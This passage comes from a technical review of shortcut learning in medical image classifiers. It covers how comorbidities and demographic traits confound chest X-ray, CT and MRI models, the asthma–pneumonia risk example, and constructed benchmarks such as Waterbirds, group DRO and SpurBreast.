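
Sex was the easiest trait to recognise but had almost no effect on disease prediction. Removing age, which the models also encoded strongly, lowered the AUC by 0.012. The strength of a trait's association with the finding in the patient records was the best predictor of its effect, explaining about half of the variation. Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments on effusion, where networks relied more on age when it was more strongly associated with the disease.

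Performance still differed between racial groups. For each finding, Kim and colleagues measured the gap in AUC between the groups where the model did best and worst, out of four racial groups. The gap averaged 0.071 before they removed race from the features and 0.070 after. They conclude that such gaps come mainly from differences in how the findings appear and how common they are in each group, not from the model's use of race. Some of the gap is probably due to chance, because AUCs are uncertain in small groups. Averaged over all findings, the four groups' AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.752 to 0.767.

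Kim and colleagues' results conflict with Yang and colleagues' partly because the two teams used different measures. Suppose that a network uses a racial shortcut that lowers every Black patient's score by 0.1. The order of the scores among Black patients stays the same, so the AUC within that group does not change, but at a fixed threshold the network misses more of the Black patients who are ill. Yang and colleagues measured missed diagnoses at a threshold, which would reveal this shortcut. Kim and colleagues used the AUC within each group, which the shortcut does not change, to test whether removing race narrowed the gap. They did find larger gaps at a threshold, with specificity differing by 14 to 17 percentage points between age and race groups.

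The subtraction also removed only information that a linear model can use. A more flexible network could still identify sex from the remaining features with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues also tried a nonlinear removal method on five traits, and sex and race again had the smallest effects, though not quite zero. They worked almost entirely with frozen features, whereas developers commonly retrain the whole network on their own data before using it. Retraining could make the network use demographic information that the frozen version contained but did not use.

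## Co-occurring conditions, recorded and unrecorded

In the X-ray models that Kim and colleagues examined, heart failure affected predictions more than age, sex or race did, although the models detected it less easily than sex or race. Heart failure was a comorbidity here, meaning a condition the patient has besides the one being predicted. Comorbidities can be good predictors, and many are easier to see than the disease. But a model that detects the comorbidity instead will miss patients who have only the disease and falsely flag patients who have only the comorbidity.

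### How one condition comes to stand for another

Two conditions may occur together because they share a cause. Smoking causes both lung cancer and emphysema, which destroys the lung's air sacs, so a patient whose scan shows emphysema is more likely to have a tumour. One condition can also lead to the other. When the heart pumps poorly, fluid backs up into the lungs and the space around them, so heart failure predicts edema and pleural effusion.

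Hospitals also take more images of sicker patients, who tend to have several conditions at once. In the MIMIC-CXR data that Kim and colleagues used, 17.8% of patients had heart failure, but those patients accounted for 33.9% of the images. For respiratory failure, the figures were 7.1% and 16.9%. If a collection mixes very ill patients with people who had one routine X-ray, almost any two serious conditions will be correlated, because each is more common among the very ill. That correlation depends on the hospital's mix of patients, whereas the link between heart failure and fluid should hold almost everywhere.

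How researchers can handle a comorbidity depends on whether and where it was recorded. Some comorbidities are among the dataset's own labels, such as the 14 in CheXpert. Others, such as diabetes, appear elsewhere in the patient's chart, and researchers can use them only if the dataset links images to charts. Kim and colleagues knew of no public chest X-ray dataset besides MIMIC-CXR that does. Still others are in no record, because no doctor diagnosed them or nobody entered them.

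### A model that sees only the comorbidity

Suppose that disease Y affects 10% of a hospital's patients, and that condition C is present in 50% of patients with Y and 10% of the others. At a second hospital, Y is just as common, but C is present in 10% of patients whether or not they have Y. Among 1,000 patients at each hospital, the numbers are:

| | First hospital, with C | First hospital, without C | Second hospital, with C | Second hospital, without C |
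|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has Y | 50 | 50 | 10 | 90 |
| Does not have Y | 90 | 810 | 90 | 810 |

A model whose only input is C flags every patient who has C. At the first hospital, its sensitivity is 50%, its specificity is 90% and its positive predictive value is 50/140, or about 36%. A flagged patient is more than three times as likely to have Y as the average patient, so the model seems useful. Its AUC is ½(1 + 0.5 − 0.1), or 0.70.

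At the second hospital, sensitivity falls to 10% and the AUC to 0.50. The positive predictive value is 10/100, the same as the share of all patients who have Y, so a patient who tests positive is no more likely to have Y than the average patient. Specificity is still 90%, so a hospital that checked only how often the model flagged patients without Y would notice no change.

Most networks would also detect some real signs of Y, so their performance would fall less. They would still do worse on patients who have Y without C, even at the first hospital.

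### Lung nodules and emphysema

Something similar seems to happen with CT scans. *Co-occurring Diseases Heavily Influence the Performance of Weakly Supervised Learning Models* (Tushar, D'Anniballe and colleagues, 2022) used 5,044 scans that software had labelled from radiologists' reports for emphysema, atelectasis, pleural effusion and nodules (small round spots that may be cancerous). The AUC for nodules was above 0.80 when the patient also had emphysema and below 0.65 when the patient had none of the other three conditions.

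Emphysema can affect much of the lung, while a nodule may be only a few millimetres wide, so the network may have learned to treat emphysema as evidence of a nodule. The paper does not report whether patients with emphysema but no nodule also got high nodule scores, which would best test this. The network probably did not just give high scores to anyone who was ill, because its AUC was below 0.60 for nodules that occurred with the other conditions.

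### Adding a disease to an X-ray

Editing an image can test a network's response to a second disease more directly, because the patient stays the same. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that adds a chosen finding to an existing chest X-ray. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. The tool adds some noise to the X-ray, then removes it, guided by a text prompt such as "right upper lobe mass", and keeps much of the original anatomy. The model learned from MIMIC-CXR what each finding looks like.

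To check the results, Cooke and colleagues made eight edited versions of each of 100 normal X-rays. Two readers, who did not know the prompts, judged 745 of the 800 images (93%) realistic. When the researchers mixed edited images with real ones, the readers judged 487 of 504 edited images (97%) realistic. Six of the eight findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the images that were supposed to show them. Emphysema appeared in only 76% and nodules in 70%, so the researchers dropped both.

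The edits were not perfectly specific. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images edited to show edema, which is medically plausible, but also in 35% to 50% of those edited to show each of the other findings.

Cooke and colleagues then added one finding at a time to normal X-rays and recorded how four existing models' scores for all six findings changed. They expressed each score as a percentile of the model's scores across the whole collection. In all four models, scores changed for findings that had not been added. Adding edema, for example, changed the score for a hernia. Ark+, a large pre-trained model, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. The pneumonia and edema scores of ELIXR-B, another large model, were especially sensitive, rising by 58 to 75 points.

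Some of these responses were correct, because the tool often enlarged the heart as well. The effect is also hard to translate into wrong diagnoses because it is measured in percentiles. Most patients' scores for a rare finding such as a hernia are close to zero, so a tiny increase can move a patient past half the collection. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may leave traces that human readers cannot see, and the models could have responded to those.

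The researchers then trained a DenseNet-121 on 65,315 real NIH images and 136,000 synthetic ones. For findings the prompt did not mention, they used the readers' results as labels, so an image edited to show edema had a label of about 0.92 for an enlarged heart. The table compares this network's AUCs with those of an existing DenseNet-121 trained only on real NIH images.

| Finding | NIH test, real images only | NIH test, with synthetic images | PadChest test, real images only | PadChest test, with synthetic images |
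|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Edema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The new network responded much less to the wrong findings, although it still overestimated pneumonia when the researchers added a mass, and an enlarged heart when they added edema. It also tended to underestimate second diseases, because each prompt added only one finding and the network learned that one disease makes another less likely. That could be a serious fault in a hospital where many patients have several diseases.

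Weakening the shortcut may explain only part of the increase in AUC. The synthetic images also gave the network far more training examples, and the generator that made them had been trained on X-rays from a second hospital. On PadChest, an external test set, most of the gains were small, and Ark+, which had been trained on many more real images, did better on five of the six findings.

### Training on several diseases at once

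Most chest X-ray networks predict many findings at once, and these findings often occur together. *C$^2$A* (2026) reports how often five findings co-occur in CheXpert. Atelectasis appears in 64% of the X-rays that show consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air), but in only 30% to 37% of those that show edema, effusion or an enlarged heart. Effusion appears in about half of the X-rays with any one of the other four findings, so its presence in 51% of edema cases does not indicate a special link between effusion and edema.

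Some of this overlap may come from the labels. The figures count uncertain findings as positive, so if a radiologist writes that a shadow could be atelectasis or consolidation, the X-ray counts as showing both.

The overlap also differs between collections because they contain different shares of healthy people. An earlier version of *RoentMod* (Cooke and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58.0% of its NIH images had no finding, compared with 18.7% of its CheXpert images. When most of the comparison group is healthy, any sign of illness helps identify patients with a particular disease.

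Many researchers treat co-occurrence as useful information. Yao, Poblenz and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to diagnose from scratch by exploiting dependencies among labels*, used a network that models the relations among the 14 NIH labels, and reported the best results on that dataset at the time. *Learning Sparse Label Couplings for Multilabel Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2025) criticises standard methods for ignoring these patterns, and *C$^2$A* uses its co-occurrence table as the starting point for part of its network. *Patch-Level Feature Selection for Thoracic Disease Classification by Chest X-ray Images* justifies such methods on the medical ground that one underlying cause can produce several findings. Training on all the findings together also lets the network use image features learned from common diseases to detect rare ones.

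However, nothing in joint training stops a network from using one disease to predict another. The total loss is the sum of the losses for the separate findings,

*L* = *L*<sub>1</sub> + *L*<sub>2</sub> + … + *L*<sub>*K*</sub>,

and each term depends only on the score and label for its own finding. If effusion helps to predict edema, using it lowers the edema term, even if the network also predicts effusion correctly. Joint training may even make this easier, because the network already has features that detect effusion.

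Training a separate network for each disease does not remove the incentive either. Tushar and colleagues found that separate networks did at least as well as a joint one on all four conditions, and clearly better on nodules and atelectasis. But they doubt that the separate networks were better at detecting nodules themselves. The nodule network learned to distinguish patients with nodules from people with no apparent disease, and many of those patients also had larger abnormalities that were easier to detect. It is unclear which kind of network relied more on emphysema, because Tushar and colleagues attribute the effect to the separate networks in their abstract but show it for the joint one in their results.

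Pathology networks trained to predict a single property of a tumour have a similar problem. Dawood, Branson and colleagues, in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, studied models that infer mutations and other molecular markers from pictures of tissue. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions* (2026). The markers are strongly associated with one another, and the models' accuracy varied substantially with the status of markers they were not meant to predict. This dependence matters for treatment because a drug may work against one mutation but not against another that usually accompanies it. A statement in the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning* advises against replacing molecular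 tests with these tools until evaluation standards improve.

The average AUC on an internal test cannot show whether joint training helps, because diseases occur together as often in the test images as in the training images. A fairer test would report results separately for patients who have only one of two associated diseases. *MEDebiaser* (2025) notes that co-occurrence is more complicated in medicine than in everyday photographs, since one condition may be a complication of the other. Removing the association completely could therefore remove real medical knowledge. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) tried to separate pleural effusion from other lung diseases during training, but their method needs someone to name the confounders in advance.

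### Conditions recorded elsewhere in the chart

A chest X-ray also contains information about conditions not among its labels. *Validation of a deep learning, value-based care model to predict mortality* describes a network trained on 14,121 outpatient X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.85 for a group of conditions that included obesity, heart failure, irregular heartbeat and diabetes with chronic complications. Diabetes has no distinctive appearance on a chest X-ray, so the network may have inferred it from signs of age, body size or other illness.

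Kim and colleagues took 20 conditions from hospital diagnosis codes and removed information about each from the models' features, as they had done for sex and race. Removing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, lowered the average AUC for the X-ray findings by 0.015. The drop was 0.011 for acute kidney injury, 0.009 for anaemia (which doctors diagnose from blood tests) and less than 0.001 for asthma and depression. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered the AUC by 0.026, less than the sum of the three separate drops (0.045), because the information about them overlaps.

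These effects are small, and they do not show that the models used shortcuts. Heart failure enlarges the heart and causes fluid to collect, so removing it also removes real signs of the findings. The codes are also imperfect because hospitals assign them at discharge, and Kim and colleagues counted a patient as having a condition if its code appeared on any admission. Some diagnoses therefore came after the X-ray or because of it.

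Wang and colleagues, who estimated each patient's risk from earlier discharge notes, found larger differences. The notes alone predicted edema with an AUC of 0.751 and a lung lesion with an AUC of 0.765. The image model's AUC for edema was 0.90 among the quarter of patients with the lowest estimated risk and 0.81 among the quarter with the highest. At a single threshold, the model detected a larger share of patients with the finding in the high-risk quarter, but it also flagged a larger share of those without it. This is consistent with the model using signs of a patient's history to raise its scores, although high-risk patients may simply have images that are harder to classify.

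### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A comorbidity can also mislead a model by making a patient appear safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s American project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a method that produced if-then rules learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

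According to Caruana and colleagues, patients with asthma who developed pneumonia did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because they usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. Suppose that 20% of these patients would die if sent home, 5% die in intensive care, and 11% of all pneumonia patients die. For patients with asthma, the data would record only the 5% death rate. A model that predicts 5% is correct as long as hospitals keep treating these patients the same way, but a hospital that sent them home because of that prediction would raise their risk to 20%.

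Whether the model needs correcting depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the uncorrected model good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under current care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. Patients with asthma have a lower risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively, as AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains.

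The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected that pattern, for example by removing the asthma variable, but they could not know what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. If pregnant women had also received more intensive care, a network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

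Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 variables, and used a more flexible model that people can still read:

ln(odds of death) = *β*<sub>0</sub> + Σ *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*<sub>*j*</sub>) + Σ *f*<sub>*ij*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*<sub>*j*</sub>).

Here *β*<sub>0</sub> is a baseline, each *f*<sub>*j*</sub> is the contribution of one variable, and each *f*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the contribution of a pair. Because the contributions are added, a doctor can look at a graph of each one separately. If the baseline risk is 10% and asthma contributes −0.3, the predicted risk falls to 7.6%. A doctor would recognise this as wrong for a patient who might be sent home. Changing the contribution to +0.3 raises the risk to 13.0% without changing the other terms. In a neural network, the effect of asthma is spread over many weights and can depend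 on every other variable, so there is no single graph to inspect or correct.

This model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a less readable random forest, so making it readable did not reduce accuracy here. It also had two more suspicious patterns, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more intensive care. Caruana and colleagues wanted to investigate further before changing those terms. They did not test the explanation for asthma either, though it is plausible.

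People will notice a spurious pattern in a readable model only if it looks wrong to them. If more intensive care had reduced the apparent danger of asthma without reversing it, the graph would still have shown asthma raising the risk, as expected, and the distortion might have gone unnoticed. Caruana and colleagues also warn that adding or removing variables and retraining the model changes the graphs, because correlated variables take over some of the effect. Deleting asthma could therefore shift part of its apparent benefit to wheezing. The method is harder to apply to an image classifier because the inputs are pixels and no variable is called "asthma".

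### Conditions that nobody recorded

Balancing a training set or matching a test set on a comorbidity requires knowing whether each patient has it, so neither is possible if the records omit it. Matching on age and sex would remove only the part of the association that those variables explain.

When charts record a condition for only some of the patients who have it, matching on the chart removes only part of the spurious correlation. Suppose that at the first hospital in the worked example, the chart mentions C for only 60% of the patients who have it. Of the 100 patients with Y, 30 have a record of C, 20 have C without a record, and 50 do not have it. Researchers match each of these patients to a control without Y whose chart agrees about C, which gives them 30 controls who have C and 70 with no record of it. About 4% of people without Y and without a record of C actually have it (36 of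 846), so about 3 of those 70 controls have C too. C is then present in 50% of the patients with Y and 33% of the controls. A model that detects only C has an AUC of about 0.585 on this test set, down from 0.70 without matching but still above chance, and researchers could easily mistake that performance for a real ability to diagnose Y.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that diagnosis codes miss many cases of obesity and depression, and that they could not adjust for treatment history because their records did not include it.

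Researchers can still calculate how strong an unrecorded condition would have to be to explain a result. This is called sensitivity analysis. Let *p* be the share of diseased patients who have the condition and *q* the share of healthy patients who have it. A model that sees only the condition has an AUC of ½(1 + *p* − *q*), so for the condition to account for the whole of an observed AUC,

*p* − *q* ≥ 2 × AUC − 1.

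The New York hip fracture model had an AUC of 0.67 after matching on patient variables. A condition 34 percentage points more common in patients with fractures could fully explain that AUC, and the scanner and order priority did explain most of it. The Adelaide model had an AUC of 0.99 after matching. To explain this, a single unrecorded condition would have to be present in nearly every patient with a fracture and almost none of the others, which is implausible.

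Epidemiologists do a similar calculation for risk ratios. If patients whom a model flags have the disease *R* times as often as the others, the E-value is

*R* + √(*R*(*R* − 1)).

For *R* = 3, the E-value is about 5.4. An unrecorded condition could explain the whole association if it were linked to both the flag and the disease by risk ratios of at least 5.4 each. If one link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

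These bounds apply to a single yes-or-no condition that would fully explain a model's performance. Several conditions together, or one that varies in severity, could explain more. A weaker condition could still explain part of the performance and cause the model to fail in some patients. The calculation cannot show whether such a condition exists, so someone with medical knowledge has to judge how large a difference is plausible.

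There is little direct evidence that image classifiers rely on unrecorded comorbidities. To show that a network uses a condition, researchers need to know which patients have it or be able to add it to an image, so their experiments involve conditions that someone has already identified. The concern rests on indirect evidence that networks can recognise many recorded conditions that are not among an X-ray's labels, and can probably do the same with visible conditions that nobody recorded. Researchers could estimate the size of the problem by hiding a recorded condition, such as heart failure, from an audit and checking how much of its effect the audit missed.

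### Whether doctors do the same

Doctors also reason from associated conditions. A radiologist who sees an enlarged heart is more likely to interpret a faint haze in the lungs as edema, and is usually right. One could object that using the same association in a network is good medicine, and that researchers should not call it a shortcut.

The objection is sound where the link between the conditions is causal and holds wherever the model will be used, as with heart failure and edema. It is weaker where the link depends on which patients a hospital admits or how it treats them. A doctor knows which conditions influenced the diagnosis and can disregard one that does not apply, but a network's score does not show whether it came from the disease or from a comorbidity. A doctor who already knows about the comorbidity may also count it twice by relying on the score. Wang and colleagues argue that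 an X-ray model's usefulness depends partly on whether it can detect direct signs of disease, rather than infer a history that the doctor already knows.

Developers can give a model this context as a separate input. *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) reports that adding the stated reason for the examination to the images raised the AUC by 4.4%, and that adding vital signs such as heart rate raised it by a further 1.3%. Even without an image, the reason for the examination predicted the findings with an AUC of 0.745, probably in part because it contains the doctor's own suspicion. The network can still infer comorbidities from the pixels, but a doctor can see the information entered, correct errors in it, and check how the score changes without it.

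## How benchmarks with inserted spurious features differ from clinical data

Unrecorded conditions are hard to study because nobody knows which patients have them. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating a spurious correlation themselves, in a dataset called a constructed benchmark. They then know what the spurious feature is, which images have it and how strongly it predicts the label. Many methods for correcting shortcuts come from work on such benchmarks, often with photographs of birds or faces, so it matters how closely the benchmarks resemble hospital data.

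### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds, which became one of the most widely used of these benchmarks. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. The researchers started with a collection of bird photographs that included an exact outline of each bird. They cut out the birds and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. *ExMap* (2024) gives the number of training images in each of the four groups:

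| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A model that used only the background would classify 95% of these images correctly, but it would misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Sagawa and colleagues therefore score models by worst-group accuracy, which would be zero for this model.

A test set with the same proportions as the training set would contain too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them reliably. The researchers therefore put half of each kind of bird on each background in the validation and test sets, which they note was possible only because they made the images themselves. To report an average accuracy, they weight the accuracy for each of the four combinations of bird and background by its share of the training set.

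With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network) had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

### Group distributionally robust optimization

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so the 56 waterbirds on land have little influence on it. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to study an alternative called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. It looks for the network weights *θ* that give

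min<sub>*θ*</sub> max<sub>*g*</sub> *L*<sub>*g*</sub>(*θ*),

where *L*<sub>*g*</sub>(*θ*) is the average loss over the training images in group *g*. Suppose one network has a loss of 0.05 on the two large groups and 2.0 on the two small ones, while another has a loss of 0.2 on all four. The first has the lower average over the training set (0.15 against 0.20), so ordinary training prefers it. Group DRO prefers the second, whose worst loss is 0.2 instead of 2.0.

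The training program keeps a weight for each group. At each step it increases the weights of groups with a high loss, rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and multiplies each image's loss by its group's weight before adjusting the network. This requires a group label for every training image, but not for the images the network classifies later.

Group DRO alone was not enough, because a large network can memorise its training images. Once it classifies all of them correctly, the loss is close to zero in every group, which leaves the method almost nothing to improve. Penalising large network weights much more heavily than usual, which makes memorising harder, raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6%. The same penalty lowered the worst-group accuracy of an ordinarily trained network to 21.3%, because a network that can no longer fit every image misclassifies images from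 the small groups first.

Accuracy on small groups also tends to be lower for new images than for training images. To allow for this, the researchers added *C*/√*n*<sub>*g*</sub> to each group's loss, where *n*<sub>*g*</sub> is the number of training images in the group and *C* is a constant they chose by trial. This term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

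They also compared group DRO with a simpler method that shows the network all four groups equally often, after tuning the settings of each:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| All groups equally often | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

On Waterbirds, the simpler method achieved most of the improvement, so having group labels mattered more than which of the two methods used them. On a text dataset in the same study, however, only group DRO helped.

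### CelebA and Spawrious

Researchers often use Waterbirds together with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a network can learn to associate blond hair with women. Nobody inserted this correlation, but the collection has labels for both hair colour and sex.

Sagawa and colleagues used CelebA to test group DRO with inexact group labels. They replaced sex with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with ordinary training, so a closely related label can be a useful substitute. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, oppose using CelebA as a benchmark because it treats gender as a binary category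 assigned by an outside annotator.

In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) considered both benchmarks too easy and too simple, since each links one feature to one class. They used an image generator to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, such as beach and snow. In one version, each breed appears in its own setting in 97% of one set of training images and 87% of another, so a method could detect that the link varies. In a second version, the breeds are split into two pairs, each pair shares two settings, and the pairs swap settings in the test images. With a ResNet-50, none of the methods they tried reached 70% accuracy on the hardest version.

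### Comparison with clinical data

Researchers using Waterbirds know the spurious feature before training, but in a hospital's data someone has to discover it. Zech and colleagues, for example, found that black and white were reversed in Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays.

Waterbirds also has only one spurious feature, while clinical images usually have several. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) examines three in one cancer model: the collection a mammogram came from, the type of examination and the model of scanner. Such features tend to be correlated with one another, so correcting for one may leave the others in place. For example, *Reverse Engineering Breast MRIs* (Konz and Mazurowski, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.52 between an MRI scanner's model and its magnetic field strength.

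The spurious feature in a Waterbirds image is the background, which is easy to see and has a clear boundary with the bird. By contrast, classifiers for Alzheimer's disease seem to use signs of sex and race that people cannot see in a brain scan, according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025). Many spurious features in clinical images, such as traces of the scanner, also affect the whole image, so researchers cannot cut them out.

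The correlation in Waterbirds is stronger than most in clinical data, although some early COVID-19 collections were an exception. The phi coefficient between bird and background is 0.87, compared with about 0.49 between hospital and pneumonia in the combined Mount Sinai and NIH data.

Every Waterbirds image has a group label, but clinical datasets seldom record the spurious feature. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had to label chest drains in part of CheXpert themselves. *SpurCon* (2026) instead uses CheXpert's existing "Support Devices" column, which covers any medical device, so patients with pacemakers are grouped with patients with drains.

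Diagnosis labels in clinical data are also less reliable than the bird labels in Waterbirds. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, which used CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) treated a finding as present whenever the labelling software had marked it as uncertain. Even a few wrong labels can make up a large share of a small group. If 1% of the landbirds on land in Waterbirds were labelled "waterbird", 35 of them would join the 56 real waterbirds on land, and 38% of that group would be mislabelled. Group DRO might then concentrate on the mislabelled images, because they would have the highest loss.

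Finally, a model can ignore the background in Waterbirds without losing test accuracy, because the test set is balanced so that the background doesn't help predict the type of bird, although it does in the wild. In medicine, the feature may carry legitimate information, as age often does, and a model that must ignore it can lose accuracy. Moyer and Golland (2021) show in *Harmonization and the Worst Scanner Syndrome* that this also happens when a scanner or site is strongly associated with a diagnosis. A method that does well on Waterbirds by completely ignoring the spurious feature could therefore be harmful if a developer used it to stop a model from using age.

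### Real images with artificial correlations

Some researchers select patients from real medical image datasets so that a feature already present in the images predicts the disease. Bender and colleagues, for example, varied the correlation between device and disease. Resampling lets researchers set the strength of the correlation while keeping the complexity of medical images.

Jabbour and colleagues used X-rays of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. They selected training patients so that a trait such as sex matched the diagnosis of heart failure perfectly, and tested the network on patients in whom the two were unrelated. They then repeated the experiment with pneumonia in two public collections. The AUCs for sex were:

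| Data | Trained without the correlation | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, respiratory failure patients | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Pneumonia, MIMIC-CXR | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Pneumonia, CheXpert | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Training sets skewed by age, race, body mass index, insurance or marital status also lowered the AUC. A training set skewed by pacemakers did not, even though a network could detect a pacemaker with an AUC of 0.97. Only 9% of the patients had a pacemaker and the test set had 111 patients, so the experiment may have been too small to show an effect.

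A perfect correlation gives a network no examples that contradict the shortcut. Müller and Berens kept a few such examples in their CheXpert training set, where 95% of the images were of either men with pleural effusion or women without it. The resulting network had an AUC of 0.79 on the original test set, 0.79 on one in which sex and effusion were unrelated, and 0.46 when the correlation was reversed. A network trained on rebalanced data reached 0.88 on both of the first two tests, so the first network's equal scores on them did not mean it was sound.

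Other medical benchmarks add an artificial feature to real images. Müller and Berens also used scans of the retina and filtered out a narrow band of detail, mostly from scans with drusen (small deposits under the retina). The AUC for detecting drusen was 0.99 on unfiltered test scans and 0.74 on scans with the reversed correlation, though the second figure varied widely between training runs. Fay and colleagues made two spurious features each match the label in 90% of cases. They later combined an artificial correlation with two that may occur naturally, one with age and one with other lung diseases.

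Resampling depends on having enough patients with each combination of feature and diagnosis. A hospital cannot produce more patients with a rare combination, whereas Waterbirds could have included more images of gulls pasted onto forests.

### SpurBreast

*SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) compared several spurious features in one collection of MRI scans from more than 900 patients with invasive breast cancer at Duke University. Each scan has about 250 two-dimensional slices. The task was to tell slices that contain a tumour from slices that don't, excluding slices near the tumour's edge.

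The researchers set aside 150 patients for testing. For each feature, they then selected training and validation slices so that the feature matched the label perfectly. For ethnicity, all the slices with tumours came from Caucasian patients and all those without came from Asian patients. For field strength, the slices with tumours came from 1.5-tesla scanners and the others from 3-tesla scanners. They examined more than 100 features and reported results for five. Some, such as nipple retraction, were too rare to use, and data on many others were missing for a large share of patients.

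They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The table gives the accuracy of the ResNet-50 first:

| Feature matched to the label | Training patients | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, small training set | 150 | 71%, 75% | 77%, 79% |
| None, medium training set | 400 | 75%, 76% | 77%, 81% |
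| Ethnicity | 200 | 85%, 81% | 72%, 71% |
| Menopause | 400 | 85%, 71% | 71%, 69% |
| Type of surgery | 400 | 70%, 75% | 74%, 77% |
| Field strength | 400 | 99%, 99% | 52%, 55% |
| Vertical flip | 500 | 100%, 100% | 52%, 52% |

The researchers created the last feature themselves by flipping some of the images upside down, so this part of SpurBreast is a constructed benchmark like Waterbirds.

Field strength and ethnicity both matched the label perfectly in training, but they had very different effects. With field strength, the networks did little better than guessing on the test set, because they had learned to call 1.5-tesla slices positive and 3-tesla slices negative. With ethnicity, the networks still learned a good deal about tumours. Won and colleagues repeated the field-strength and flipped-image experiments ten times with different patients and got similar results each time.

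The likely reason is that field strength is much easier for a network to recognise. On the same Duke scans, Konz and Mazurowski's network identified it from a single slice with 98.2% accuracy, even though Won and colleagues saw no difference between the two kinds of image. The validation results also fit this explanation. The correlation was still perfect in the validation set, so a network that could reliably recognise ethnicity from a slice could have scored close to 100%, but the two networks scored 85% and 81%. When two features predict the label equally well, networks seem to rely on the one that is easier for them to detect, whether or not people can see it.

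Reviewers for the conference that published SpurBreast noted that this comparison used training sets of different sizes, tested each feature in only one direction, and included no statistical analysis. Won and colleagues replied that the dataset was their main contribution and that the experiments were illustrations. Having fewer training slices (4,974 against 6,490) could partly explain the drop for ethnicity, from 77% and 79% with the small baseline to 72% and 71%. Field strength also correlates with other scanner settings, so the networks may have used a combination of them.

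SpurBreast also cannot show how often networks use field strength in practice. Every patient in the Duke collection has cancer, and a typical scan contains slices both with and without a tumour. A random selection of patients would therefore show almost no correlation between field strength and the label. The researchers created the correlation by discarding slices, and a weaker natural correlation might have much less effect.

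A natural correlation of this kind exists in scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. *PANDA* (2026) reports that only 20.7% of the healthy people in its training data had been scanned at 1.5 tesla. A network trained on the MRI scans alone classified 52.2% of healthy people scanned at 1.5 tesla as ill. This is consistent with a shortcut, but the network's AUC was lower at 1.5 tesla (0.695, against 0.814 at 3 tesla), so those scans were probably also harder to classify.

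### The case for constructed benchmarks

The main advantage of a constructed benchmark is that researchers know what caused an error. In clinical data, when a network misses a pneumothorax in a patient without a chest drain, the cause may be either the absence of the drain or the smaller size of the pneumothorax. In Waterbirds, the researchers chose the background independently of how hard the bird was to recognise, so a large difference in accuracy between backgrounds is good evidence that the network used them.

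Researchers can also change one property at a time. Bell and colleagues measured how much a spurious correlation adds to the difficulty of a task with

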